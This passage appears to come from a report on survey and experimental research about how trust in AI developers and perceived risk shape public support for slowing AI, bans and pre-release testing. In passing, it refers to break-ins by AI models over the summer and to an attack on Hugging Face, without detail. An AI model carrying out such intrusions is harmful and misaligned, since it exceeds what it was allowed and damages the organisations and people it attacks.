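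Three more questions measured support for slowing AI development, and another three measured support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on the data centers that could train it, and on sentient AI. People who trusted the companies more were less supportive of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.41, and of bans, with a correlation of −0.26. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

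The researchers then compared people of similar age, income, politics and other characteristics. The table shows how much support changed, in standard deviations, with an increase of one standard deviation in each attitude. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.

| Attitude | Slowing AI | Bans | Slowing AI, allowing for perceived risk | Bans, allowing for perceived risk |
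|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |

People who trusted companies more were less supportive of slowing AI, even when compared with people who saw the same amount of risk, though the link was only about half as strong in that comparison. Trust was no longer linked to support for bans once perceived risk was accounted for. Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for either policy.

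The results for government count partly against the rival theory. People who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies, with a correlation of 0.68 on the simplest measure, but they were less supportive of slowing AI (−0.28). Trust in government predicted more support for slowing AI only when the researchers compared people who trusted companies and AI systems equally. So Americans seem to differ in how much they trust institutions generally, but in 2023 the more trusting ones wanted fewer restrictions.

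Trust in companies mattered less for views on bans than for views on slowing AI, which is odd because a ban would hurt the companies more. Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may be part of the reason. All three statements about bans were in favor of them, so people with this tendency would have seemed to support bans, and they may also have said that they trusted the companies. One of the three statements about slowing AI was against it, which partly cancels the bias. If agreement bias did play a part, the true link between trust in companies and opposition to bans is stronger than the table shows.

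The study didn't ask about tests before release. A person who trusts OpenAI to be careful may see no need to slow it down but still want an outsider to check its work.

### Heavy users want government involvement but not a slowdown

The best evidence that people make this distinction comes from Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. The survey included 2,717 people who used AI every day both at work and at home, a group that makes up about 6% of Americans. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did. They were also less worried about every listed harm and much less inclined to slow or stop AI.

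Yet 74% of these heavy users said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all respondents. They also gave nearly the same answers as everyone else about how involved the government should be in eight areas, including privacy and child safety.

The 3-point gap is too small to show that heavy users want more government involvement, since the margin of error for 2,717 people is about 1.6 points even before weighting. But it is surprising that they don't want less, because they worry less and trust companies more, and both should reduce their demand for rules. Their greater trust in government may offset this, as the rival theory predicts.

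The question was also vague, since government involvement in "development" could mean paying for research, which an AI enthusiast might welcome for reasons unrelated to safety. The answers about privacy and child safety are better evidence, because government involvement in those areas would mostly mean protecting people.

Heavy users differ from other Americans in many ways besides trust. They are more likely to be young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds call themselves early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic didn't publish figures for how much more heavy users trust AI companies, or how much less they want a slowdown, so it is impossible to say how closely trust is related to support for a slowdown.

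Bullock and colleagues' results suggest that trust may be part of the explanation. People who encountered AI and news about it more often were less supportive of slowing AI down, by 0.16 standard deviations for each standard deviation of exposure. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared people with equal trust in companies, government and AI systems.

Party differences also suggest that people can trust developers more without wanting fewer tests. Republicans trust AI brands more than Democrats do, but in the AI Policy Institute's survey the two groups equally supported mandatory testing before release.

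### Evidence from seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults from opt-in panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. On average, respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" at 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7.

People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it as more of an opportunity, after adjusting for country, age, education and other differences. People with high trust in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust. The 95% interval for the trust difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.29, so there may be no link, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust substantially lowers support for regulation.

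Lundgren and Tallberg also ran the analysis with answers grouped into just two categories, agreement and everything else. In that version, people with high trust in technology companies had about 30% higher odds of agreeing. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 40.

People who trusted technology companies also tended to trust their government (a correlation of 0.44), so a small positive link would fit the rival theory. But trust in government hardly predicted support for regulation either. A small positive link could also appear if some people chose high numbers on every scale, which would make them look both trusting and keen on regulation.

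Agreeing that AI "requires regulation" is a much weaker position than wanting to slow AI down, which probably explains much of the difference between these results and the American ones. Agreeing doesn't even imply wanting governments to write the rules, and the survey's later description of possible rules included self-regulation by technology companies.

An experiment in the same survey tested what kind of regulation people prefer. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

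Respondents were about 12.5 points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They were only 2.9 points less likely to choose it if companies would write the rules. Rules written by companies reduced support by 10.5 points in China and 2.8 in the United States, while Brazilians slightly preferred them.

People who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government rules, though they still leaned toward them. People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, but their views on who should write the rules differed less from other people's. Trust seems to affect who people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules. The researchers randomized the proposals, not people's trust, so this compares different kinds of people, and they had not planned the comparison by trust.

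Comparisons between countries give mixed support to the idea that trust in developers lowers demand for safeguards. In India and South Africa, people trusted technology companies more than their governments by especially wide margins, and support for regulation was lowest, at 4.77 and 5.07. But people in China were the most optimistic about AI and also the most supportive of regulating it, at 5.59. Seven countries are too few to settle the question because they differ in so many other ways.

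### Does distrust cause worry, or worry cause distrust?

Distrust of AI developers may lead people to think AI is riskier and therefore to want safeguards. But worry about AI could also cause the distrust. Someone who thinks AI might kill people may conclude that only a reckless company would build it, and may want strict rules because of the same danger. A general dislike of big business could also lead someone to distrust AI companies and to favor regulating them, as they would oil companies or banks.

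Research on other hazards suggests that trust can affect how risky something seems. In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich had people rate 25 hazardous technologies and activities. When people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities in charge saw less risk and more benefit, but trust had no significant correlation with either when people knew the hazard well. This suggests that people who can't judge a danger themselves rely on those who manage it.

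The study's findings plausibly apply to AI, though it didn't cover AI, because few people could judge for themselves whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Bullock and colleagues also cite a 2002 study by Cvetkovich, Siegrist and two others as evidence that people who trust an industry tend to judge information about its companies favorably. If so, an OpenAI system card might mainly reassure people who already trust the company.

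In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who trusted technology companies more tended to see AI as less of a risk (a correlation of −0.37). If Siegrist and Cvetkovich's findings apply to AI, this correlation should be weaker among the roughly 3,274 respondents who answered all three questions about AI correctly. The survey data could be used to check this, but the test would be crude, because one of the questions only asked people to pick out Anthropic as an AI company from a list that included a shipping firm and an insurer.

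In the American data, perceived risk can account for nearly all of the link between distrust of AI companies and support for bans, and for a little over half of the link between distrust and support for slowing AI. Trust in AI companies had a correlation of −0.39 with perceived risk, and perceived risk had a correlation of 0.64 with support for bans. If perceived risk were the only link between trust and support for bans, their correlation would be the product of these figures, −0.25, and it was actually −0.26. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI, so the same calculation gives −0.23, compared with an actual −0.41.

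But the calculation gives the same answer whether distrust causes worry or worry causes distrust. If distrust causes worry, a company could reduce support for bans by winning people's trust, but if worry causes distrust, better public relations wouldn't help much unless they also made AI seem less dangerous.

Another problem with comparing people who perceived equal risk is that it probably hides part of the effect of trust. The survey asked whether AI was likely to harm people, not whether it would do so if developers took no precautions. Many people probably answered with something closer to *r*(1 − *h*) than to *r*, so their answers already reflected their trust in developers. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test what caused what, and call for experiments.

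### What experiments can add

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments to test whether companies can discourage regulation by restraining themselves. They studied environmental policy, not AI, and tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary programs in which companies limited the damage they did to the environment. In experiments like these, researchers decide at random who receives which information, so any difference in opinion afterward must come from the information or from chance.

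Relatively modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra explained that companies may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves, so that burdensome rules seem unnecessary. In the formula, a voluntary program raises *h*.

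If people respond to AI companies in the same way, developers' promises could affect legislation even when those promises do little for safety. Wang and colleagues observe that much AI policy worldwide relies on voluntary action. Besides the White House and Seoul commitments, they list codes of conduct from Canada and the G7 group of rich democracies, and a risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

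Still, the effect may be weaker for AI. No AI agreement has covered the whole industry. The White House accord had only six signatories, none of them Chinese. Verasight found that the public is also suspicious of the companies' motives, and people who think a promise is self-serving have little reason to raise their estimate of *h*.

Polls from before and after the accord show no sign that it reduced demand for regulation. About two-thirds of respondents said the government was doing too little to regulate AI in both the Annenberg survey from early 2026 and the ABC News poll that began ten days after the signing. This is weak evidence, because the pollsters and questions differed and many respondents may never have heard of the accord. The break-ins by AI models over the summer may also have raised demand for rules enough to offset any drop the accord caused.

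No comparable experiment on AI developers' voluntary commitments seems to have been published. However, a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko, which Bullock and colleagues summarize, found that presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. This is some evidence that worry can increase demand for rules, though losing a job to AI is a very different danger from an AI-assisted attack on a hospital.

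Perceived risk probably explains more of the demand for safeguards than distrust does. It was the stronger predictor in both the American and the seven-country survey. Distrust of developers probably adds to the demand for slowing AI, since the two were still linked among people who saw equal risk. It is less clear whether distrust adds much to the demand for tests before release, because neither survey asked about them.

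A better experiment would vary people's trust in a developer and their sense of how dangerous AI is separately. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that a developer had misled investors about its revenue, which is dishonest but unrelated to the dangers of AI. Separately, they could tell a random half that a new model can find flaws in hospital software. Everyone would then say whether they wanted outside tests before release and whether they wanted AI to slow down. If the revenue story by itself increased support for tests, that would be good evidence that distrust causes some of the demand for safeguards.

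News of a real incident would work less well for this purpose. The attack on Hugging Face made AI look dangerous and OpenAI look careless, so either impression could cause a change in opinion.

An independent audit might increase both trust in a developer and demand for rules. People who read that an auditor had approved a model might trust its developer more, and they might also conclude that audits work and that every developer should have to undergo one. Researchers would therefore need to ask separately about trust in the audited company and support for mandatory audits.
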